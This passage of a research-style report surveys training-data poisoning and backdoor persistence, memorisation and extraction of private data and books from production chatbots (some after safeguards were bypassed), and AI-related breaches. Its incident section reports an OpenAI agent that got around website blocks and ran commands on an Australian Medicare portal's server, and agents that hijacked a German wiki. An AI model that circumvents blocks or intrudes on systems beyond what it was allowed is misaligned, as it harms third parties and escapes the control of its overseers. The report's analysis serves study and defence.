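Graf and colleagues also studied advertisements, which could let an attacker pay to put text on thousands of websites without asking their owners. They found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 stored pages. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, because the advertisement loads only when a browser runs the page's code, and Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run it.

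They then loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser. Most of the advertising slots filled, but 76% of all slots held the advertisement in a separate frame that browsers isolate from the surrounding page, so the extracted text did not include it. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but it was either Google's automatic topic suggestions or stray program code. The test left out sponsored articles and other advertising that site owners place themselves, which may well end up in the extracted text but is harder to buy in bulk.

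Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested this on pages that had already passed the filters, and used GPT-4o mini to paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. Gibberish survived in 1.2% of documents, and poison that taught a model to repeat its instructions survived in 1.0%. When the poison was meant to make a model answer harmful requests, the harmful content survived in 70% of documents. The trigger survived in only 6.7%, which would disable most of the backdoors. Claims that one company is better than another survived in 65.3%.

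Rewriting is therefore a fairly good defence against strange strings but a poor one against opinions. In *Phantom Transfer*, likewise, paraphrasing every training example often left the planted preference in place. The 250-document attack also seems less likely to work through comments, because the gibberish that Souly and colleagues planted is the kind of text that rewriting removes.

### How long the effect lasts

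Graf and colleagues tested how planted comments would affect a model. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on Dolma 3 web text, mixing in short questions and answers that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. The poison made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens. They then fine-tuned the models on clean chat and safety examples.

The test measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring the attacker's company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. A model with no preference would score about 50%. At the highest dose, the 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 71.5% before fine-tuning, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. Even the lowest dose raised the score to 63.7%.

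Fine-tuning removed most of the effect, especially in the larger models. At the highest dose of poison, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift and the largest kept 14%. The largest model's remaining shift was 2.6 points at that dose and 3.3 points with a tenth as much poison. With 20 test questions for each pair of companies, differences this small could be noise.

The doses were also large for an attacker who can only post comments. The 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so even 0.001% is roughly 10,000 comments in the finished dataset. At the survival rates above, the attacker would have to post about 260,000 comments, or fewer if they chose the pages carefully.

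The fading seems to conflict with Hu and colleagues' results for agents, in which the backdoor survived three stages of post-training and larger models were more vulnerable. *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), which supplied the design for Graf and colleagues' poison, also found that, at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, three of its four attacks measurably survived post-training. By contrast, *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) found that clean fine-tuning almost erased simple backdoors, though triggers optimised to survive it lasted much better. The table compares the studies that give figures for the effect of later training.

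| Study | What the poison taught | Measure | Effect of later clean training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graf and colleagues | To favour one company, with no trigger | Percentage points above a clean model | 18.6 to 7.4 (65 million parameters); 19.0 to 2.6 (1.3 billion) |
| Hu and colleagues | To run a command when a file path contains a certain word | At least one success in 32 tries | 92.0% after the first stage, 92.7% after the third (4 billion) |
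| Zhan and colleagues | To issue a command when a trigger appears | Success on triggered inputs | 100% to between 7% and 20% after fine-tuning |
| *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* | To respond to a simple trigger | Success on triggered inputs | Down to 0% (1.5 billion) or below 5% (1 billion) |

The studies disagree partly because they use different measures, and one success in 32 tries is a lenient test for a backdoor. But Hu and colleagues' largest model still responded to the file-path trigger about half the time on a single try, so the measure can't explain the whole gap. Model size probably can't either. The two studies' ranges overlap between 600 million and 1.3 billion parameters, yet the effect remaining after post-training generally shrank with size in one study and grew in the other.

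The format of the tests probably matters too. Graf and colleagues tested each model before fine-tuning with questions in exactly the same format as the poison, and afterwards in a chat format the poison had not used, so some of the apparent forgetting may be due to the change of format. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the backdoor rarely worked before post-training because the model hadn't yet learned the chat format, and it emerged when the first stage of post-training taught that format. Graf and colleagues therefore took their starting measurement under the best conditions for the attacker, while Hu and colleagues took theirs under some of the worst.

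The variety of the poison may matter even more. Graf and colleagues used 40 short question-and-answer pairs in each experiment, so at the highest dose the largest model must have seen each pair about 26,000 times. Hu and colleagues' prose documents stated the rule as a fact and covered 10,000 topics in 50 styles. Hu and colleagues suspect that such documents teach a general belief, which clean training doesn't correct, while examples to imitate teach a habit that clean conversations overwrite. Graf and colleagues' pairs look more like the imitation transcripts that mostly failed in Hu and colleagues' tests than like the prose documents.

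A secret trigger isn't enough to make the effects of poisoning last, since the effects of the simple triggers in the other two studies faded under clean fine-tuning. Zhan and colleagues also added their backdoor to a finished model, so it may have been more superficial than one learned throughout pretraining.

An attacker who can only post comments may find durable poison harder to deliver than other kinds. Hu and colleagues' strongest attack needed about half a million full documents, each containing an exact command and web address that a rewriting model might alter. However, its trigger was an ordinary word in a file path and its documents were fluent prose, and the same features helped Graf and colleagues' claims survive rewriting. Neither study tested whether the command would also survive rewriting.

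## Experiments on the leakage of sensitive data

A model that retains planted text can also retain private text. If someone's phone number is in the training data, a stranger may be able to extract it by asking the model questions, without breaking into the database it came from. Sensitive data can also leak from the updates that devices send in federated learning, from the embeddings (lists of numbers representing text) that retrieval systems store to search their documents, and from ordinary device readings when someone combines them.

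### Why models memorise

A language model can use grammar and general knowledge to help predict the next word of most sentences, but it can predict the digits of a phone number only if that number appeared in its training data. Training can therefore reduce the error on those digits only by storing them in the model, and each additional copy of the number in the data is another opportunity to store them.

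In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) added biographies, book passages and other texts to the training data of their own models to test how repeating a text affects memorisation. They chose at random whether each text appeared 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, so they could separate the effect of repetition from that of the text itself. With a model of 8 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, 16 copies of a biography were enough for an attacker who knew the rest of it to pick the missing detail from a list almost every time. An attacker who knew only the person's name did much worse. Models with 8 billion parameters memorised texts after fewer copies than models with 1 billion.

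Models do not memorise most of their training text. Earlier estimates cited in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) range from 0.1% to 10% of training sequences. A model may memorise a text without ever producing it in practice. When researchers get a model to reproduce memorised text, they call it extraction.

### What researchers have extracted

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) describes the best-known early extraction of training data from a commercial chatbot. When asked to repeat one word endlessly, ChatGPT sometimes output text from its training data. The researchers recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages for $200. Of 15,000 outputs they checked for personal information, 16.9% contained memorised details such as email addresses and phone numbers.

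The same researchers gave ChatGPT the beginnings of 1,000 passages that they knew it had memorised. It completed only 3.5% of them, while a related model with less training as a chatbot completed 75%. Chat training had apparently hidden the memorised text without removing it, so a company that tested only ordinary prompts would have greatly underestimated the leak.

Later production models have also reproduced whole books. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues gave four of them the opening of a book and repeatedly asked for more (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). They counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. The table shows their best results for the first Harry Potter novel.

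| Model | Share of novel recovered | Longest passage, in words | Cost of continuing the text | Safeguards bypassed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 | Yes |

The settings differed between models, so the table doesn't rank their safety. It also shows an extreme case, because Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that another model was already known to have memorised heavily. Even so, most of their runs recovered 10% or less. They recovered nothing from a novel published after the models' training ended, as expected if the other text came from memory. A famous novel has many copies and quotations online, while a private person's address may appear on one page. The experiment shows that safeguards on these models could fail,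 but it gives little evidence of how often the models would reveal someone's address.

A more recent study, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, reported that fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book, but this claim is weaker than it looks. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that the figure counts matches as short as five words. The experimenters also generated about 100 times as much text as the book contains, using prompts that summarised its passages in order, so many short matches could be coincidences. Cooper, who also worked on the study with Ahmed, accepts that the longest matches, of hundreds of consecutive words, are genuine.

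### Personal details and lucky guesses

Researchers usually count a model's output as extracted training data only if it matches at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, because a model can sometimes predict shorter sequences it has never seen. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) gave a 32-billion-parameter model the beginnings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from articles written later. The model correctly produced the next 10 tokens for 7.54% of the training passages. By their calibrated estimate, it would do the same for 1.84% of passages it had never seen, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation could be ordinary prediction. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%.

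This is a problem for privacy research because phone numbers and email addresses are much shorter than 50 tokens. In *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), researchers gave the open model GPT-J 6B a blank email header 5,000 times. On average, its replies contained 374 different addresses that appear in its training data, which includes emails from the energy company Enron. Checking the addresses against the training data rules out invented ones, but a company's addresses often follow a pattern, so the model could have produced some by combining a common name with the company's domain.

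*Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that clues in the prompt explain most reported leaks. Luo and colleagues tested three models in 32 languages, giving each the text that came just before an email address or phone number in its training data. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, reproduced 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers. In the successful cases, the prompt already contained most of the answer, with an average overlap of 90% for email addresses and 85% for phone numbers. Some prompts included a fax number that differed from the phone number by only a digit or two. When the researchers excluded prompts with strong clues, recovery fell to almost zero.

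Both results can be right, because addresses in a collection of company emails recur in many messages, while many of the contact details that Luo and colleagues took from web pages probably appear only once or twice. Their filter may also discard some addresses that the model did memorise, since a memorised address can also be easy to guess.

Ordinary users should see much less leakage than attackers. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared prompts made of everyday sentences with prompts copied from training documents. At most 0.03% of responses to the everyday sentences were complete copies of training text at least 50 tokens long, versus 0.14% to 0.52% for the copied prompts. With no prompt, the models often reproduced as much training text as they did with the copied prompts, but most of it was software licences, code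 and templates that appear many times in the training data.

### Membership inference

Sometimes the mere presence of a record in the training data is sensitive. If a hospital trains a model on the records of patients with a certain disease, anyone who can show that a person's record was included learns the diagnosis. Membership inference tries to determine whether a record was included, usually by checking whether the model predicts it better than it would a record it wasn't trained on.

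Researchers score these tests by AUC, the chance that a test rates a randomly chosen training record as more likely to come from the training data than a randomly chosen outside record. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Many early successes at identifying a language model's training records came from a flawed comparison. The WikiMIA benchmark used Wikipedia articles from before a model's training cutoff as training records and later articles as outside records. The later articles mention later dates and events, so a program could tell the groups apart without using the model. Wei and colleagues avoided this by choosing at random which texts to include in training. The table gives the best score among their four tests on a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 500 billion tokens.

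| Copies in the training data | Biographies | Passages from little-read books |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.571 | 0.545 |
| 4 | 0.686 | 0.620 |
| 16 | 0.897 | 0.813 |
| 64 | 1.000 | 0.996 |

Stronger attacks are only somewhat more successful. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) tested a demanding method in which the attacker trains many additional models for comparison. It worked on models of up to 1 billion parameters, but the AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, October 2026) reported a best score of 0.68 among 18 methods. When the texts inside and outside the training data came from mismatched sources, some scores moved by as much as 0.42, enough to make a useless test look good or the reverse.

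Even when the average over all records is near 0.7, a few people can be seriously exposed, because a test that fails on records with one copy may succeed almost every time on records with 64.

The main obstacle to auditing a finished model is finding comparable records from outside its training data. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes building the comparison group from types of identifier that already occur in training data. An auditor could then test a model without retraining it or needing records that its developer held back from training.

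### Updates and search vectors

In federated learning, each device calculates its update from its raw data, and sometimes an attacker can reverse the calculation. Suppose a car trains a simple model that predicts journey time by multiplying each input xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adding a constant b. If L is the model's error on one trip, and g is how fast that error changes with the prediction, then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}=g\,x_i,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b}=g,\qquad\text{so}\qquad x_i=\frac{\partial L/\partial w_i}{\partial L/\partial b}.$$

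Suppose the inputs are the trip's starting distance east of the city centre, in kilometres, and its hour of departure. If the gradients for their weights are 6.4 and 16, and the gradient for the constant is 2, dividing the first two by the third gives 3.2 and 8. The server has now recovered both inputs, although the car never sent them.

If the car averages its gradients over many trips, this division gives only a mixture of the trips' data. Larger models produce many such mixtures, which an attacker may be able to separate. In *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, Zhu, Liu and Han (2019) recovered images and text by adjusting random data until it produced the same gradients as the victim's data. Large batches and several rounds of training on the device make this harder. Secure aggregation would hide each car's update from the server, but it would also make malicious updates harder to spot, as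 described earlier.

Retrieval systems create a similar risk. To find relevant documents quickly, they often convert each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. The numbers look meaningless, so a company might store them less carefully than the documents. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) describes a model trained to guess the text behind a vector, convert the guess into a vector, and use the difference between the two vectors to improve the guess. After repeated corrections, it recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly.

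That attack requires access to the program that produces the vectors, and longer passages are harder to recover. But 32 tokens is enough for a name, an address and a diagnosis, so a company should protect the vectors as carefully as the documents.

### Joining harmless readings

A phone's presence near one mobile mast at nine o'clock reveals very little, but a few such readings together can distinguish its owner from everyone else in a dataset. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2013) examined 15 months of phone location records for 1.5 million people, with the names removed. Each record gave only the hour and the nearest mast. Four randomly chosen records per person were enough to single out 95% of the people, and two were enough for more than half.

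A rough calculation shows why so few points are enough. Suppose a city has a million phones spread evenly over 1,000 masts. One point narrows the search to about 1,000 phones. If people moved independently, a second point would narrow it to about one. But neighbours often work in the same district and commute at the same time, so it usually takes a few more points.

To put a name to a record they have singled out, an attacker also needs to know from another source where the person was on a few occasions. The traffic system in the earlier example could be that source. If a driver reports four jams through the app under their own name, anyone who has both those reports and the operator's "anonymous" phone records could probably find the driver's record. They could then trace the same phone to a clinic, a place of worship or a lover's house.

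Blurring the data helps only a little. De Montjoye and colleagues found that uniqueness falls roughly with the tenth root of the resolution, so recording places ten times less precisely would reduce the share of people with unique records by about a fifth.

Combining a person's scattered public traces used to take patience, but language models can now do some of the work. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) examines the privacy risk of this. A model can also connect records in its own training data. Wei and colleagues trained a model on conversations between people with invented personalities, then gave it a description of a personality and asked which of ten usernames it belonged to. Its best accuracy was 34%, compared with 10% by chance, when the conversations appeared 64 times in the training data.

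### Whether volume protects people

Leakage may matter less as datasets grow, since each person's record becomes a smaller part of the whole. There is good evidence that this holds for memorisation. Wei and colleagues put the same texts into 100 billion and 500 billion tokens of other data, and the models trained on the larger set memorised them less well. When the texts appeared only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had forgotten them.

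Dilution helps here but did not in Souly and colleagues' experiments, probably because ordinary text contains many phone numbers that can interfere with a memorised one but nothing like a backdoor's trigger. However, developers tend to enlarge their models along with their data, and larger models memorise more, which could cancel some of the benefit.

The privacy risk of extra data depends mostly on whose data it is. Records about other people help to hide a person, while more records about the same person expose them. Increasing the copies of a biography from one to 16 raised the membership score from 0.571 to 0.897, and using four location points instead of two made most of the remaining people unique. A city that wants a larger dataset would therefore protect drivers better by collecting one week from each of 52 drivers than a full year from one. Connected devices tend to do the opposite,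 because they report on the same owner every day.

### Removing or hiding records

Copies drive memorisation, so removing duplicates is the obvious first step, but in the 2023 ChatGPT study, models trained on deduplicated data leaked only slightly less text in total. The researchers attributed this to coarse deduplication that missed many repeated passages. Finer matching would still miss facts repeated in different words. When Wei and colleagues trained models on paraphrased biographies, an attacker could still recover the personal details. An attacker who knew only the name was more successful when the model had trained on many versions of a biography than when it had trained on exact copies.

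Developers can also mask personal details, replacing names and numbers with placeholders before training. Luo and colleagues cite earlier research in which data still leaked after masking. Masking also does not protect the phone records above, which identified people although they contained no names. Removing a record from a finished model is even harder. Wei and colleagues tried three methods, and all of them also damaged the model's knowledge of similar records it was supposed to keep.

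Differentially private training guarantees a limit on how much any one record can influence the model, which these methods do not. The training program caps the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise to the average. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a Google model with 1 billion parameters, then the largest model with openly available weights to be trained this way from the start. The researchers set ε at 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, which means that including a sequence could make any result at most about 7.4 times as likely, apart from the small allowance δ. They tested about a million samples of the training data and detected no memorisation, although they did detect it in every version of Gemma trained without this protection.

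The table compares VaultGemma's scores, in percent, with those of an ordinary Google model of the same size and of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing how a description continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Social situations (SIQA) | 46.2 | 49.3 | Not reported |
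| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Privacy probably doesn't account for the whole gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because Gemma 3 is a newer design and VaultGemma used the data and methods of Gemma 2. The Google researchers estimate that privacy sets a model back by about five years of progress. It is unclear how this setback would change for the far larger models now in general use.

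The guarantee also covers individual sequences rather than people, so it weakens when information is repeated, like the secret in five emails in the earlier example. The training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, which by the simplest accounting raises ε to 14, the same value as the very weak iOS 10 setting. However, the memorisation tests suggest that the model leaks much less than this worst case allows.

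The large loss on trivia is probably systematic. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-J 6B on Wikipedia articles that included AI products launched after its original training. They had it write articles on those products and measured what share of its claims the real articles supported. Without differential privacy, the share was 37.7%. It fell to 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at the stricter ε = 8. A model that had never seen the new articles scored 32.9%, so the model trained at ε = 8 had learned nothing measurable about the new products.

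It also made false statements where it lacked facts. Ramesh and colleagues found that a privately trained model learns a fact only if the fact recurs several times. This follows from the privacy guarantee, because the training program can't distinguish a rare fact that is useful, such as an unusual side effect of a drug, from one that is private, such as the name of the patient who had it.

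## Incident reports and surveys of organisations

In the best-documented recent losses of data through AI suppliers, the thieves used stolen passwords, keys and access tokens rather than extracting the data from a model. They often got these credentials from a supplier or a piece of shared software.

### Mercor and LiteLLM

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for AI companies. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to Nolan (2026) in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. In March 2026 it was affected by an attack on LiteLLM, a free software library that developers use to connect their applications to AI services.

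The attack appears to have started with a third program, a security scanner called Trivy that LiteLLM's developers used to check their code. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that a hacking group called TeamPCP got a LiteLLM maintainer's credentials by compromising Trivy. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) describes this origin as only likely. The attackers then bypassed the project's release process and uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, the public repository from which Python programs download libraries.

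The malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes on 24 March. (The Next Web's date of 27 March can't be right, because LiteLLM was already posting updates about the attack on 25 March.) The malicious versions searched each computer for cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets, and sent these to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

LiteLLM is reportedly downloaded 97 million times a month, so about 90,000 downloads would normally take place in those forty minutes. The number of infected computers was probably much lower, because many systems request a fixed, older version, and those versions were safe. But a company could be infected without having chosen LiteLLM, because other AI tools install it automatically.

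Mercor confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. Much of the rest of the story comes from people with a stake in it, including an extortion gang that calls itself Lapsus$ and the lawyers suing Mercor.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| The attack on LiteLLM affected Mercor | Mercor's own statement |
| The breach may have exposed company and user data | Mercor's confirmation, as Nolan reports it |
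| Thieves took up to four terabytes, including source code and database records | The gang's claim |
| The data include names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 people | Allegations in a lawsuit |
| The data reveal how AI companies train their models | Press reports that no company has confirmed |

Reports differ even on how much data the gang claimed to have stolen. Smalley's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* gives the figure as hundreds of gigabytes. The gang had reason to exaggerate because it was auctioning the data, but it very likely had at least some real data, since it published samples that included what looked like internal messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The total size is a poor guide to the harm, because about three of the claimed four terabytes were supposedly video interviews and identity documents,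 while the user database took up only 211 gigabytes.

Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI investigated but kept its projects going. According to The Next Web, the AI companies worried most about the possible loss of their criteria for selecting data and their instructions for labelling it. A competitor could learn a lot from these. Since Mercor worked for several rivals at once, one breach could expose the methods of all of them.

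The first class action followed on 1 April. *Mercor Data Breach*, a page by Hausfeld, one of the law firms involved, describes another from 21 April, and OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* reports at least seven. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, some plaintiffs also allege that Mercor monitored contractors' computers, shared the results with clients and trained AI models on recorded job interviews. Mercor says it strongly disputes these "speculative claims".

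The breach doesn't seem to have deterred investors. By July Mercor was in talks to double its valuation (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*), although it had lost Meta's business over the breach. In August Australian police charged two men over their alleged roles in TeamPCP (Vicens, 2026, *Australian police arrest two men accused of widespread open-source software hacking*).

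After the March attack, LiteLLM's developers built a new release process with isolated environments and stronger security checks. On 21 October that process published another malicious version. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traces the attack to a master key that LiteLLM had accidentally published in May. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, explains that the company noticed at the time and deleted the file containing it but never revoked the key. Anyone who had copied the key could still use it, and in October an attacker used it to gain control of all of LiteLLM's code repositories.

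The compromised October release of LiteLLM stayed on PyPI for about two hours, and users downloaded it about 49,000 times. It also went out to the registries that distribute LiteLLM's official container image (a ready-to-run package of the software), which had been safe in March. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models the accounts could use. As of 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach from this second attack.

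Stolen credentials also feature in a lawsuit against Fireworks AI, a supplier to Uber. Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Sued Over Uber Driver Data Breach* (2026) describes the complaint, in which a former driver says he uploaded his licence to Uber to prove his identity. He alleges that an intruder used compromised credentials to reach images of drivers' licences in cloud storage that Fireworks was responsible for securing. These are allegations, though Uber has begun notifying drivers of the breach. If they are accurate, the intruder reached the data through a company most drivers had probably never heard of.

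### A chatbot's keys and a carmaker's location data

Companies used Drift, an AI chat agent from Salesloft, to talk to potential customers. They connected it to their customer records in Salesforce with an OAuth token, a digital key that lets one program use an account in another without the password. In August 2025, someone stole these tokens and used them to copy large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts.

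Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the theft for Google in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*. For at least ten days from 8 August, the thief ran queries that counted and then exported records of users, accounts and customer support cases. The thief then searched the stolen records for passwords and cloud keys, which customers often paste into support cases when asking for help.

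Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August. Google initially thought that only the connection to Salesforce was affected. Two days after publishing its report, it found that the thief had also used Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. It then advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised.

Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. These are the organisations the thief might have reached, and far fewer may have lost anything valuable. Larsen and colleagues found no flaw in Salesforce's core platform. The thief used stolen tokens, which worked as designed.

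AI is relevant to the theft mainly because assistants become more helpful as users connect them to more accounts, so the supplier of a popular assistant comes to hold access tokens for a great many companies. The language model inside Drift had no known part in the theft, and an ordinary program with the same tokens would have been just as useful to the thief.

In December 2024 the German magazine Der Spiegel revealed that Cariad, Volkswagen's software subsidiary, had left data from 800,000 electric cars accessible online for months. DPA's *Data leak at VW subsidiary affects 800,000 electric cars* (2024) reports that the data included owners' contact information and, for 460,000 of the cars, precise locations.

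The weak point was a memory dump, a copy of a program's working memory, which contained the keys to Cariad's storage on Amazon's cloud, according to Techzine. Anyone with those keys could see where a car was, even when it was switched off. Der Spiegel could track more than 30 Hamburg police cars and found the cars of two German politicians. Techzine gives the accuracy as 10 centimetres, but this is probably the precision at which Cariad stored the coordinates, since satellite receivers in ordinary cars are usually off by metres.

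Volkswagen said that passwords and payment data were not affected, but this isn't very reassuring, because a home address is much harder to change than a password. Cariad had tried to anonymise the data, but the group that exposed the leak confirmed that it could be matched to the owners' personal details, according to Złotowski (2025), in *Data leak affecting owners of Volkswagen Group electric vehicles*, a question to the European Commission from a member of the European Parliament. Even without contact details, a few known locations would have been enough to single out most drivers, as the phone records described earlier show.

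The leak involved no AI system. But a city that buys a carmaker's data to train a traffic model depends on companies like Cariad to protect that data, and the city could not have noticed this mistake.

### An AI agent as the intruder

In June 2026 an AI agent broke into an Australian government website without being told to. In *Press conference* (2026), Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that OpenAI researchers had asked an internal model to research public spending on medicine, and that when websites blocked its requests, it looked for ways around the blocks.

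The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament. After failing to get non-public data from a national health institute, it turned to a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It found a way to run commands on the portal's server through the public interface, without an account or password. It read parts of the server's internal files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file.

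OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials. Albanese said there was no evidence that the breach had affected individuals, though the investigation was still under way when he spoke in September.

OpenAI took a long time to find and report the breach. After reviewing billions of agent runs, its security team had documented the incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. OpenAI told the Australian government 29 days later, in an email to an address meant for tips from the public. Government staff first looked at the email about a day and a half later, and it took nine days for the news to reach the prime minister's office. The agency that ran the portal apparently hadn't noticed the intrusion itself.

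Controls failed on both sides. The portal's server accepted commands from strangers, and OpenAI gave an agent internet access without ensuring that it would stop when a website refused it. The second failure is a newer kind. Most of the risks discussed so far come from connected data reaching an AI system, but here the connection let the AI system damage somebody else's data and computers.

### Agents, propagandists and protesters who plant text

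The Medicare breach counts as a very small integrity incident because the agent's test file changed what was on the server. Fortune (2026) reports a more serious incident from earlier in 2026, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki and ran their own message board on it. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters had reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

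Developers collect text from sites like wikis for training data, so what agents write on a wiki could end up in later models without anyone intending it. There is no report that this happened here.

Propagandists may be trying to do the same thing on purpose. The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin stories in many languages. The sites have few human readers, which led some researchers to suspect that they are meant to influence AI systems. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims about a third of the time.

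*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov et al., 2025), a study in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, found a much weaker effect. Only 5% of the answers from the four chatbots tested repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Pravda websites. Alyukov and colleagues attribute most of these cases to data voids, topics that reliable sources barely cover. A chatbot that searches the web for an obscure rumour may find only the sites that invented it.

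The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. NewsGuard asked only about claims the network was known to promote, and some of its prompts were leading or openly malicious. That is a reasonable way to test whether chatbots can be fooled, but the results are weak evidence of how often they mislead ordinary users. The data-void explanation also fits the retrieval experiments described earlier, in which planted documents were less effective when they competed with many genuine ones.

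Neither result shows that propaganda has changed a model's training. A chatbot can repeat a claim that it learned in training or has just looked up, and when it cites a Pravda page, it more likely looked the claim up. If so, the developer can fix the problem by blocking the sites from search results. Both audits are more than a year old, so current chatbots may do better or worse.

TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes a growing online movement of activists who openly aim to make future models less useful by publishing misleading or corrupted material for them to learn from. The article treats this as both a protest and a real security concern.

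The activists have probably picked the hardest kind of poisoning. To make a model worse in general, they have to outweigh the clean text on a huge number of topics, which planting a backdoor doesn't require. Their corrupted pages also have to get through the developer's filters, which rejected most pages in Graf and colleagues' tests. Developers can also see the movement's methods because it recruits in public. The activists could still do some harm on topics that few pages cover.

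### What organisations report

News coverage favours dramatic incidents, so surveys are a useful check on how common AI breaches are. The best-known figures come from IBM's annual *Cost of a Data Breach Report*. According to IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated*, the 2026 edition is based on a study by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, of 602 organisations worldwide that suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. IBM, which sells security products, sponsored the research and analysed the results.

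More than 20% of these organisations reported a breach that targeted AI models or applications (IBM, 2026), up from 13% the previous year (IBM, 2025). Of the firms with an AI-related incident, 92% had inadequate access controls for their AI systems (Joos, 2026, *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic access controls*), down from 97% the previous year (IBM, 2025).

The 20% comes from a sample in which every organisation had suffered a breach of some kind, so it doesn't mean that a fifth of all organisations have had an AI breach. IBM's separate headline figure, that one in four malicious breaches were "AI-enabled", counts attacks in which criminals used AI, mostly to impersonate people or write malware.

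The 92% figure is weaker evidence for access control than it appears because it lacks a comparison with firms that had no AI incident. If 60% of those firms also had inadequate controls, the odds of an incident would be nearly eight times as high for firms with inadequate controls as for the rest. If 90% did, the odds would be only about 1.3 times as high. The second case is quite possible because few companies had mature controls for AI in 2025.

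The wording also leaves room for judgement. The 2025 release refers to firms "lacking proper AI access controls", while the 2026 figure is for "inadequate" controls, and a company that has just had a breach is likely to conclude that its controls were inadequate. The drop from 97% to 92% is therefore not good evidence of progress. The rise from 13% to more than 20% is more likely to reflect a real change, but it could simply be that more companies now have AI systems to attack.

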